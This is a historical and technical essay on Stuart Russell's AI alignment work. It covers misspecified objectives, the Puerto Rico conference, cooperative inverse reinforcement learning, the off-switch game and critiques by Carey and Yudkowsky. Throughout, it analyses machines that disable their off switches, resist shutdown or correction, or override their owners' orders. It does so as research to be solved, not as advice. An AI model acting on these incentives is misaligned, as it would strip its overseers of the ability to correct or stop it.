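Russell then claimed that the designer may well write the utility function imperfectly, because human values are very hard to specify. In another essay for Edge, from about the same time, he wrote that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI researchers, like economists, took the utility function as given. When a machine with a bad function did something stupid, AI researchers would say that its decisions were excellent and the function was at fault. Russell replied that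 nobody would accept this excuse from him, because people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works.

A bad objective matters less if somebody can switch the machine off. Here Russell relied on Steve Omohundro's argument, already in the textbook, that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay switched on and gather resources. Suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver parcels. It will deliver 50 tomorrow if it stays on, but there is a one in ten chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts, so it can expect to deliver 45. If it first spends time disabling the switch, it will deliver 49 for certain. It therefore disables the switch, without any fear of death or desire for power. If disabling the switch meant delivering six fewer parcels, the machine would leave it alone. The argument therefore depends on how easily the machine can disable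 the switch, and Russell's "sufficiently capable" has to include that condition.

### Why the missing variables go to extremes

Russell warned that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the result. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get what they asked for, not what they wanted.

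A small example shows how it happens. A machine has 100 units of some resource to divide among three goods, and its objective counts only the first. Each unit it gives to the second or third good is a unit it could have given to the first, so it gives the first good all 100. The person it works for cares about all three and values each one by the logarithm of its amount:

$$V = \ln x + \ln y + \ln z, \qquad x + y + z = 100$$

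The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so each additional unit of a good is worth less to the person than the one before. If there are already *x* units, one more adds about 1/*x* to V. Moving a little from a good with more units to one with fewer therefore raises V, so the best division is a third each.

| First good (the machine's score) | Second good | Third good | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
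| 10 | 45 | 45 | 9.92 |
| 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10.52 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 10.09 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 7.72 |
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |

At the top of the table, the machine's score and the person's value rise together. A weak optimiser that moves from 10 units to 33 looks like a success, so its owner has no reason to suspect the objective. Problems appear only when the machine gets better at optimising. Russell's argument therefore implies that good behaviour from a limited system is poor evidence about how a more capable system with the same objective would behave.

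The claim fails if the goods don't draw on the same resources. Suppose each comes from its own stock of 100 units. The machine takes everything in the first stock and has no reason to touch the others, so the person loses nothing by leaving them out of the objective. The claim can also fail if the objective has a limit, since a machine that only has to provide 40 units of the first good may leave the other 60 alone. Russell was therefore right to write "often", but his claim about resources implies that these exceptions are rarer. A chess program doesn't compete with its owner for anything today, but one that could turn money, land and electricity into better chess would compete with its owner for nearly everything.

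In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Russell's doctoral students, formalised the idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about *L* features of the world, the machine's objective includes only *J* of them, and all the features draw on the same limited resources. They proved that if the machine keeps optimising and settles in some state, every feature left out of the objective is at its lowest possible level there. They also gave the conditions under which endless optimisation drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low, as it does in the table. The two remedies they found were to write objectives that refer to the whole state of the world and to let the person revise the objective as the machine goes along. Their theorem assumes a shared limit on resources, so it doesn't show how often real tasks have one.

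Organisations that already worried about AI took up the essay quickly. CSER summarised it on 8 December. Bostrom's group at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), presented it as a description of its own position, which suggests that little of the reasoning was new. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, reproduced the core argument in a few sentences in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* and later asked researchers about it in surveys.

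### Objections from the same discussion

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected on Edge that people who fear superintelligent machines project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal comes from elsewhere, so a very clever robot would have no reason to depose its masters. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* quotes this passage and points out that Pinker had granted half the case for concern. Russell also assumed that intelligence and goals are separate, but he held that most goals give a machine a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, so it can be a threat without any ambition.

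The remaining question is whether anybody would build a machine that pursues one goal so relentlessly. Russell answered that mainstream AI research had always aimed to build machines that make better decisions, whatever their utility function, and that the field was spending billions a year on this. His answer describes what researchers were trying to do, but it does not show that they would give a system wide powers and an open-ended goal before noticing that the goal was wrong. Pinker's side had a stronger case on that point than the Edge discussion showed.

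The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled because the alarmists seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Russell agreed that this argument was unconvincing, and listed it with those about the spontaneous emergence of consciousness and evil intent. He thought many contributors were answering these arguments and ignoring those of Omohundro and Bostrom.

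Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what advantage a machine would gain by making itself unalterable. The parcel machine would gain one by its present goal, because it would deliver no more parcels if its owner turned it into a lawnmower. MIRI made this argument at the time, while Russell's essay only implies it. Kelly also said that no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. MIRI answered with the trading algorithms that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital. That case shows how fast software can do damage, but the cause was a software fault, not a badly chosen goal. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, argued that the intelligence matters much less than the machinery it controls. Russell did not answer him by name, though he wrote that a system connected to the internet could act through "billions of screens and most of our infrastructure".

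The only contributor Russell contradicted by name was Rodney Brooks, the roboticist behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, who thought the relevant advances might be centuries away. Russell replied with the story of Rutherford and Szilard. The story is a good argument against certainty, and Brooks was certain. When Tegmark asked him that December whether he was really only 99% sure that human-level AI would not arrive in his lifetime, he replied that he was 100% sure. The story is a weaker argument against someone who thinks the chance is small, because forecasters have also erred in the other direction, as when they promised flying cars.

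### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Russell had described to GiveWell a plan for a small retreat, with money to follow a few years later. The actual events were larger and came in a different order. In early January 2015, Tegmark's institute held a conference at a beach resort in Puerto Rico under the deliberately dull title "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Tallinn paid so that attendance was free. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants from revealing who had said what.

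Tegmark knew that leading AI researchers would hesitate to attend a meeting run by physicists they had never heard of, and he credits Russell with solving the problem. With Russell involved, the organising committee could recruit people from universities and companies, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The caption to the group photograph names nearly eighty people, among them Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk, the future OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and Tom Dietterich, then president of the AAAI. Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan, two of the researchers Russell had told GiveWell to talk to, also attended. The attendees did not all agree, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended the view that digital minds are the natural next step in evolution. In a poll of the AI researchers there, the median estimate of when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely was 2055, and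 some guessed it would take hundreds of years.

Musk announced on 4 January that he would pay for a research programme, though the organisers did not disclose the amount, $10 million, for several days. He had nearly backed out on 27 December, fearing that safety research would give reckless developers something to hide behind. The worry was reasonable, and Tegmark, who describes Musk getting over it in one bad phone call, does not really answer it. About 300 teams requested some $100 million in total, and a panel chose 37 of them. Russell had expected funders to want a framework first, but Musk funded the research before much of one existed.

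The open letter came out of the same meeting. According to Quanta Magazine, Russell drafted it and was the first to sign, and Tegmark describes it as a written statement of the conference's consensus. It recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and stated, "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Almost everyone at the conference signed, and after Musk posted a link on 11 January the total passed eight thousand. Volunteers checked the names by hand to remove entries such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet".

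The signatures are weak evidence that researchers accepted Russell's argument. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign the letter because they wanted safer self-driving cars, and Tegmark notes with some pride that its most alarming word was "pitfalls". Headlines about preventing a robot uprising appeared anyway. Russell had told GiveWell that his colleagues avoided the subject of superintelligence partly out of embarrassment, and the letter's eight thousand signatures made it much less embarrassing to discuss.

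### What the researchers were to work on

The letter was based on a longer document, which the Puerto Rico participants discussed and revised and AI Magazine printed that winter. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term priorities. Some of the short-term questions were for economists and lawyers, such as which jobs machines would take over first, who would lose out, and whether carmakers would be sued over the remaining deaths if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 a year on American roads. On autonomous weapons, the paper only lists questions, including whether a ban could work and how armies should use such weapons if they are legal. Russell had already taken a side on that issue, so the neutral wording suggests how much he was willing to compromise to keep a broad group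 together.

The part for computer scientists has four headings, and the long-term list repeats them for much more capable systems.

| Heading | The question | Short-term work | Long-term work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Did I build the system right? | Proofs about software and its components | Proofs about systems that rewrite themselves |
| Validity | Did I build the right system? | Better specifications of good behaviour | Machines that learn what people value |
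| Security | Can outsiders tamper with it? | Detecting intrusions and malicious software | Containing a system that is itself the threat |
| Control | I built it wrong; can I fix it? | Handing control between autopilot and driver | Systems that do not resist shutdown or change |

Most of Russell's later work depends on the difference between verification and validity. A verification theorem has the form "if the surroundings satisfy assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A system with a flawless proof can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues illustrate a wrong requirement with the textbook's robot vacuum cleaner, which dumps its dirt and cleans it up again. One can prove that the robot collects as much dirt as possible, but not that this is what the owner wanted, because the owner's wishes aren't written down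 in a form that a proof can use.

Under long-term validity, they explain why writing down more would not help. Translating even the law literally into a utility function is far beyond anybody's ability, and the result would be a poor guide, since lawmakers expect readers who already share their background values. They suggest inverse reinforcement learning as one possibly viable approach and cite Russell's papers of 1998 and 2000. The technique, absent from the GiveWell notes of February 2014, was thus on the agenda within about a year, along with several rivals. At the end they reject the charge that their agenda is "anti-AI" and say AI researchers have a duty to make sure that the effects of AI are good. Russell and Norvig had written in 2003 that researchers would have such a duty if the effects looked likely to be bad, a condition Russell had dropped by 2015.

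### "Provably aligned"

Both Edge essays end by calling for a new goal for the field, intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". (Russell now regrets the word "alignment".) In March 2015 he gave a lecture on the future of AI to a standing-room-only audience at a meeting of the American Physical Society in San Antonio, Texas. While there, he told Quanta Magazine that he had chosen the phrase to provoke, because "provably" and "human values" do not seem to belong together. He said that people reveal much of what they value in how they behave. A proof would show that a machine can learn most of these values from people's behaviour, and that once it has the basics right it "cannot be very harmful", even if some values remain unclear or in dispute.

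That is a weaker aim than the phrase suggests. It also leaves a gap, as Russell admitted in his undated essay for Edge, because nobody knew how much damage a small error in values might do as machines got better at deciding. In the example of the 100 units, the damage depends on the kind of error, and a machine could make either of two kinds while still getting "most" of human values. Suppose the machine has learned that the person values each of the three goods by the logarithm of its amount, but gives the first a weight of 0.8 where it should be 1. It divides the units 28.6, 35.7 and 35.7, which gives the person a value of 10.50 out of a possible 10.52. Now suppose it has the weights almost exactly right, at 1.01, 1 and 1, but has not learned that additional units are worth less and less. It adds up the weighted amounts, so it gives all 100 units to the first good.

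Proofs about the physical world are also difficult because nobody can describe the world exactly. Russell borrowed an approach from engineers who study systems that join computers to physical things. To prove that an air traffic control program prevents collisions, they assume only that no aircraft can accelerate beyond certain limits, and the theorem holds as long as real aircraft stay within them. This works for aircraft because their limits are known. Russell and colleagues acknowledged that for machines that learn, the existing guarantees covered mostly unrealistic cases and still needed impossibly large amounts of data.

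A machine that rewrites itself is even harder to verify. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Similar limits apply to most interesting questions about what programs do. Engineers can still prove a good deal about a particular program. Their proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system, give a strong guarantee against crashes. But if a machine could turn itself into any program, a proof about the machine would have to cover all of them, and Turing's result rules that out. Russell told Quanta Magazine that a real machine would write its next version from its present program and its experience, which might narrow the range enough for a proof. He said "we don't have much knowledge" about how far experience could change the machine.

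*Research Priorities* describes a related obstacle. A machine that designs its successor would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove this even about itself, so the machine cannot prove it about a successor whose reasoning is at least as powerful as its own. Russell and his colleagues left open whether there was a way around this.

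People also disagree about values, which mathematics can't resolve. Russell first suggested that machines should err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but immediately added that this might be difficult. If one person wants the heating at 18 degrees and another wants it at 22, for example, a machine that does nothing may leave the house at 12. He thought a domestic robot would need a good cross-section of human values simply to avoid cooking the cat when the fridge is empty and the children are hungry. He expected "a values industry" to grow up around the problem, because one such mistake would put buyers off.

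He also gave this commercial incentive as a reason for optimism in Edge. It is a good reason to expect well-behaved household robots, but a much weaker one where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, or where the first serious mistake leaves no chance to correct it. His other reasons were that there is a huge record of what people do and what they think of it, that machines can share what they learn, and that learning values does not seem harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

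His last reason was a design idea. The machine would start with very broad assumptions about what people might value, and it would be averse to risk. Before doing anything serious, it ought to talk with people at length and read their history and literature to find out what they want. A robot that learned its owner likes coffee would learn to play its part in a decision problem it shares with the owner, without coming to want coffee itself. Russell did not explain how the machine would know when it had asked enough.

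## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game, 2015–2017

In March 2015 Russell could describe a robot that learns what its owner wants without coming to want it too, but he had not published any mathematics for this idea. An early sketch appears under the label "Cooperative IRL" (inverse reinforcement learning) in his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The slides are undated but quote a 2014 forecast, so he finished them in 2014 or later. Russell proposed looking for a reward function for several agents that leaves people as well off as possible when each agent does the best it can given what the others do (a Nash equilibrium). The slides also include the broad starting assumptions and the aversion to risk that he described on Edge.

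In June 2016, Russell and three Berkeley colleagues published a simpler model in which the person and the machine both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is.

### One reward, which only the person can see

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues identify two faults in the obvious plan of having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and adopt it. The first is that a robot learning from someone who wants coffee would end up wanting coffee for itself. Giving the robot the fixed objective of getting the person what the person wants solves this. The second fault is harder to repair. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the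 steps, point out the spare beans and show what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

They therefore modelled the situation as a game between a person and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Russell later renamed such games assistance games.

| Part of the game | What it stands for |
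|---|---|
| States | Every way the world can be |
| Actions | What the person can do, and what the robot can do |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions |
| θ | The person's objective, which only the person sees |
| Reward | One number per step, the same for both players, which depends on the state, both actions and θ |
| Prior | The starting probabilities of each state and each θ, which both players know |
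| Discount | How much less a later reward counts |

At the start, chance picks a state and a θ. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot's only evidence about θ is the person's behaviour. Because they share the reward, the person gains by making θ clear and the robot gains by finding it out, so the designer doesn't need to include teaching or learning in either player's objective. Russell (2017) summarised the approach in his January slides as "three simple ideas": the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the best evidence of what they are.

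Games in which the players have different private information are usually very hard to solve. A good strategy has to allow for everything the other player might have seen, and the computation can grow doubly exponentially. The paper's main theorem shows that CIRL games are easier. Both players see the state and each other's actions, so the only private information is θ. One can therefore imagine a single coordinator that sees only what both players can see and directs them both. The coordinator tells the robot which action to take. Because it doesn't know θ, it gives the person a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, and the person applies the rule.

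The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a kind of problem AI researchers already knew, in which one agent acts in a world it can only partly see. The hidden part of the world is small. With 1,000 states and 100 possible objectives, the coordinator has 100,000 combinations to track. It also follows that the robot can forget the history of the game, since it needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ to act optimally.

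With three actions for the person and 100 possible objectives, the coordinator has 3^100 rules to choose from at each step, a number with 48 digits. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. Their method also works for people who are not perfectly rational.

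The theorem has a more basic limit, which the 2016 paper acknowledges. It finds the best pair of strategies for two players who can agree on a plan before the game starts, but engineers can program only the robot's half of that plan.

### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

The paper's small example shows how teaching arises from the shared reward. A person owns a workshop that makes paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to them and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

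Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects the person to act this way infers that θ is below a half, and its best guess is the average of that range, 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is then 51, so the person gains about 4 overall by giving up 0.02 on the demonstration.

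How far from 0.5 does the lesson still pay? If θ is above a half, the expert's choice leads to a total of 2θ + 90θ, and the lesson leads to a total of 1 + 50. The lesson is better when

$$92\,\theta < 51, \qquad \text{that is, } \theta < \tfrac{51}{92} \approx 0.554$$

By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92, about 0.446. The person should make one of each when θ is between these limits, while an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. Even if the robot knows that the person is teaching, its best reply is still 50 of each, because one of each still implies an average θ of 0.5.

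The example is enough to prove that expert demonstrations are not always best, but the gain from the lesson is small. Averaged over every possible θ, the expert's approach earns 69 and the lesson adds about 0.27, because it helps only the 11% of people who are nearly indifferent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulation on a grid where some squares carry more reward than others. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steers the robot along a path so that it can learn the rewards. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and drives itself. An expert demonstrator heads for the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where that square is and little else. An instructive demonstrator gives up some reward to visit another good area as well, and the robot then estimates the rewards much more accurately. They tested 500 randomly drawn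 reward functions with 3 features and 500 with 10. The instructive demonstrations did better on all three of their measures, including the reward the robot lost by not knowing the true objective.

The demonstrators in this experiment were programs that computed what a good teacher would do. The results therefore show that a robot using standard IRL learns more from good lessons, but not whether real people teach this way. The 2016 paper predicts that experienced users will, and that designers who assume expert demonstrations will be wrong. In a follow-up test, the robot learned best when it assumed that the person chose well but not perfectly. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, and when it assumed perfection, it couldn't tell apart the many objectives that led to the same path.

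### Why a machine would leave its switch alone

In November 2016 the same four researchers applied the model to the problem that had worried Russell since he read Omohundro. Alan Turing had suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell summarizes Omohundro's argument against this as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In 2015 researchers at MIRI and Oxford had tried to alter a machine's utility function so that it would accept being switched off, but managed only to make one that was indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists two older kinds of remedy, making a machine indifferent to shutdown and making it ignore the possibility. The Berkeley group added another, making the machine uncertain about its objective.

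*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to the person and the off state is worth 0, but the robot is unsure about U.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the game with a digital assistant that is considering an expensive hotel for its owner. As far as the assistant can tell, the booking is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it simply books, the expected value is the midpoint, 10. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it proposes the booking and waits, she will stop it whenever U is below zero and allow it otherwise. There is a 60% chance that U is positive, and the average positive value is 30, so waiting is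 worth

$$0.6 \times 30 + 0.4 \times 0 = 18$$

Waiting is worth 8 more than booking because the owner prevents a loss that has a 40% chance of occurring and averages 20. The assistant leaves the switch alone because the switch lets its owner use what she knows to improve the result. This works only because her decision depends on U. If lightning cut the power half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 5, and the assistant would do better to protect itself.

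The theorem generalises the example. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 95% sure of its plan gains a little by waiting.

### How much error the argument can stand

People make mistakes. Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. She then blocks some good bookings and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

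$$(1-e)\times 18 + e\times(-8) = 18 - 26e$$

This falls to 10, the value of booking at once, when *e* is 8/26, or about 31%. Above that rate, the assistant should book without asking her. The threshold shrinks quickly as the assistant becomes more confident.

| Possible values of the action | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Error rate above which the machine stops waiting |
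|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −20 to +80 | 30 | 32 | 5.9% |
| −5 to +95 | 45 | 45.1 | 0.3% |
| Exactly 45 | 45 | 45 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove as a corollary that a machine certain about what a person wants gains nothing by waiting for that person's decision, even if the person never makes mistakes. If there is any chance that the person will make a mistake, the machine has an incentive to disable its off switch. They don't think this is always bad. For example, it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery to give the child a big red off switch.

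The kind of mistake matters as well as the rate. In the off-switch paper people mostly err when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action is 1/(1 + *e*^(−U/β)), where *e* is now the constant 2.718 and β measures how careless the person is. With β at 10, the hotel guest decides wrongly 27% of the time when 10 is at stake but only 5% of the time when 30 is. Her overall error rate is about 14%, and waiting is still worth 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes without regard to the stakes, it would be worth 14.4. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

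$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore pays when the robot is unsure and the person's decision responds to what is at stake, and it costs more when the robot has a strong view and often gets overruled. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error.

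When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a simulated robot more uncertain than its evidence justified, it had a stronger incentive to wait but was less useful to its owner, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from. Their game also leaves out the time and annoyance of being asked. If these mattered to the hotel guest by more than 8, the assistant should book without asking.

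All of this assumes that the robot considers the true value of U possible. Suppose the owner has just lost her job, so the true value of the booking is −40, but the assistant's model doesn't allow for this and puts the value between +10 and +60. The assistant then calculates that she can only make things worse by interfering. If she reaches for the switch, it has to treat this as a mistake, since none of its hypotheses offers another explanation. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, and the true one started at zero.

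### Obedience and value

Russell and his group examined this weakness first, in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). They studied a robot that receives an order at each step and chooses whether to follow it, and they defined obedience as the probability that it does. They compared a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's objective from the orders and then does what it judges best.

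If a person sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that infers what the person wants does better than one that always obeys, provided its model of the person is right. It must sometimes disobey, since a fully obedient robot can never do better than its owner's decisions. "Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot is completely obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's simulations, obedience fell as the robot learned, until it followed only the orders that were the best available. Robots with more erratic owners took longer to learn but eventually gained more by using their own judgement. This is an awkward result for anybody who hoped that uncertainty would keep a machine deferential, because the learning that makes the machine useful also makes it less deferential.

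In the paper's simplest case, the robot's model implies that the ordered action can never be best. Suppose a heating system can set a house to 12, 20 or 28 degrees and assumes that comfort rises or falls in proportion to the temperature. Under that assumption one of the extremes is always best, so the system never obeys an order for 20 degrees. In the simulations, robots whose models left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did well. So it is much better to give a machine too many hypotheses about human preferences than too few.

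Milli and colleagues also proposed a way to check whether the robot's model is flawed. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, ten orders in their test, and calculates how often its model would have led it to follow each order had that order been the first it received. With a suitable method of estimating the objective, it should find that it would nearly always have obeyed. If it doesn't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying permanently. In the simulations, this recovered much of what a robot with missing features would otherwise have lost. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

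### Carey's sign error

Ryan Carey thought that this still asked too much of the programmers. His paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), which MIRI supported, describes a game in which the machine's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. A faulty machine uses 2 + 52θ instead and calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person orders.

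In 5% of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The person then loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative value however well they play. Adding an off switch that the machine may use or ignore doesn't help, because switching off is worth 0 and the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on. It has already learned all it can about θ and still has the wrong formula, so the order to shut down gives it no information that would change its decision.

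Wiring the machine to obey shutdown orders makes its value positive again. The person can order the safe action and then shutdown, which gains 1 if the machine works and 0 if it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid situations where the wiring applies if it can. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a machine that works properly will then shut down too and do nothing useful. Carey's other fix gives the machine exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, and avoids the switch if doing so would slightly increase its reward, for instance because it could reuse the parts.

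The off-switch theorem is still true, but it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the reward are right, and Carey's machine breaks that assumption. He points out that people want an off switch for when everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having specified the reward, the prior and the list of actions without a critical error. The trial period proposed by Milli and colleagues has the same weakness. A machine whose sensors confuse a good action with a bad one will predict its owner's orders perfectly during the trial and then choose the bad action for ever.

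Carey wanted a shutdown module small enough for engineers to verify, in a machine with no incentive to remove it, and he thought CIRL could probably accommodate one. His 10% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often real systems contain such errors. That doesn't weaken his objection much, because the switch is needed precisely when nobody knows whether a system contains them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident machine would be difficult to correct, and had left the problem of wrong models for future work. Later researchers accepted Carey's point, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites it as showing that machines may still resist correction if their designers specify the uncertainty badly.

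*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that would be enough for a CIRL machine to respect shutdown. The machine must be able to work out the hidden factors behind the person's decision, know what the person has observed, and be able to bring about its own shutdown, and the person must never request an unnecessary shutdown. These requirements are strict, and the last resembles the first theorem's assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Researchers have not settled what a machine that accepts shutdown should do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the common requirement that the machine must never cause a shutdown request, on the grounds that a machine about to do something catastrophic ought to encourage one.

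### Deference that ends when learning ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even if the programmers make no mistakes. It concerns what happens later in the machine's life, and MIRI published it as the problem of *updated deference* in an article written by 2017. Suppose a machine has three theories of what people want. It acts on one, and its programmers run to switch it off. The machine should conclude that this theory is wrong. If it can't tell which of the other two is right, it may do better to let the programmers shut it down and pursue their goals without it. So far, this is the reasoning of the off-switch game.

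The machine could instead avoid the switch, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on what it has learned. In the hotel example, an assistant that could disable its switch and find out the true value of U would book whenever U was positive, which is worth 18. Waiting for an owner who errs 5% of the time is worth 18 − 26 × 0.05, or 16.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. MIRI's article adds that a sufficiently capable machine can foresee this, and so has a reason to protect itself from the start.

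If the machine ends up with the right objective, the owner can no longer switch it off but gets what she wanted. The danger is that it learns everything it can and still has the wrong objective. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an Astral Codex Ten blog post that printed replies from both Russell and Yudkowsky, gives a deliberately silly example in which a machine wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People are useful to the machine only until they tell it the colour.

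Russell answered that this machine is completely certain of a terrible objective, which can happen only if its designers gave every sensible objective a probability of zero. A reasonable prior would start broad and narrow gradually, and meanwhile the machine would act cautiously and ask permission. If the prior omits the true objective but includes one close enough to give the person 99.9% of the benefit, the result is probably still far better than people could achieve unaided. He treated avoiding the switch and continuing to observe as one more action the machine could propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem with it, and if it isn't, the machine has a reason to ask.

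Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen well short of certainty. It then acts on the average of the remaining theories. He expected that for any learning rule people now know how to write down, this average would be far enough from human values to destroy everything people care about. He agreed that a rule for learning values is easier to write than the values themselves, but objected that a machine with such a rule still wouldn't let anyone switch it off to correct the rule.

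Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a machine that has finished learning could have a badly wrong objective. If it couldn't, losing the off switch would hardly matter. Russell's figure of 99.9% assumes it couldn't, because the figure measures closeness by how well the person does in the end. In the 100-unit example, a machine that was almost exactly right about how much each good matters still gave everything to one of them. Nobody has shown that a broad prior will reliably avoid such errors, and Yudkowsky hasn't shown that every rule people could write must lead to them. His argument does show that uncertainty can't permanently replace an off switch, because the machine has a reason to defer only while it has something to learn from the person.

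### What behaviour cannot settle

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann, then at the University of Toronto, reached a discouraging conclusion about how much a machine can learn from watching people. Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner, and it includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. A machine observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

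A person who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may prefer tea but always pick what she likes least. Or she may have no preference and make coffee out of habit. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour. Their proof assumes that the machine already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so watching her longer would not help. Whatever the machine then does, its loss under at least one of the reward functions that fit her behaviour is at least half the worst possible loss.

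Scientists normally choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't work here. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The account on which she has no preferences contains almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The perverse account is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so those two are about equally simple. The sensible account is probably longer than the one with no preferences, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed what people would pay for things, and it seemed to affect chocolate more than wine. A full account would have to say by how much, and why. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is longer,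 and call this a conjecture.

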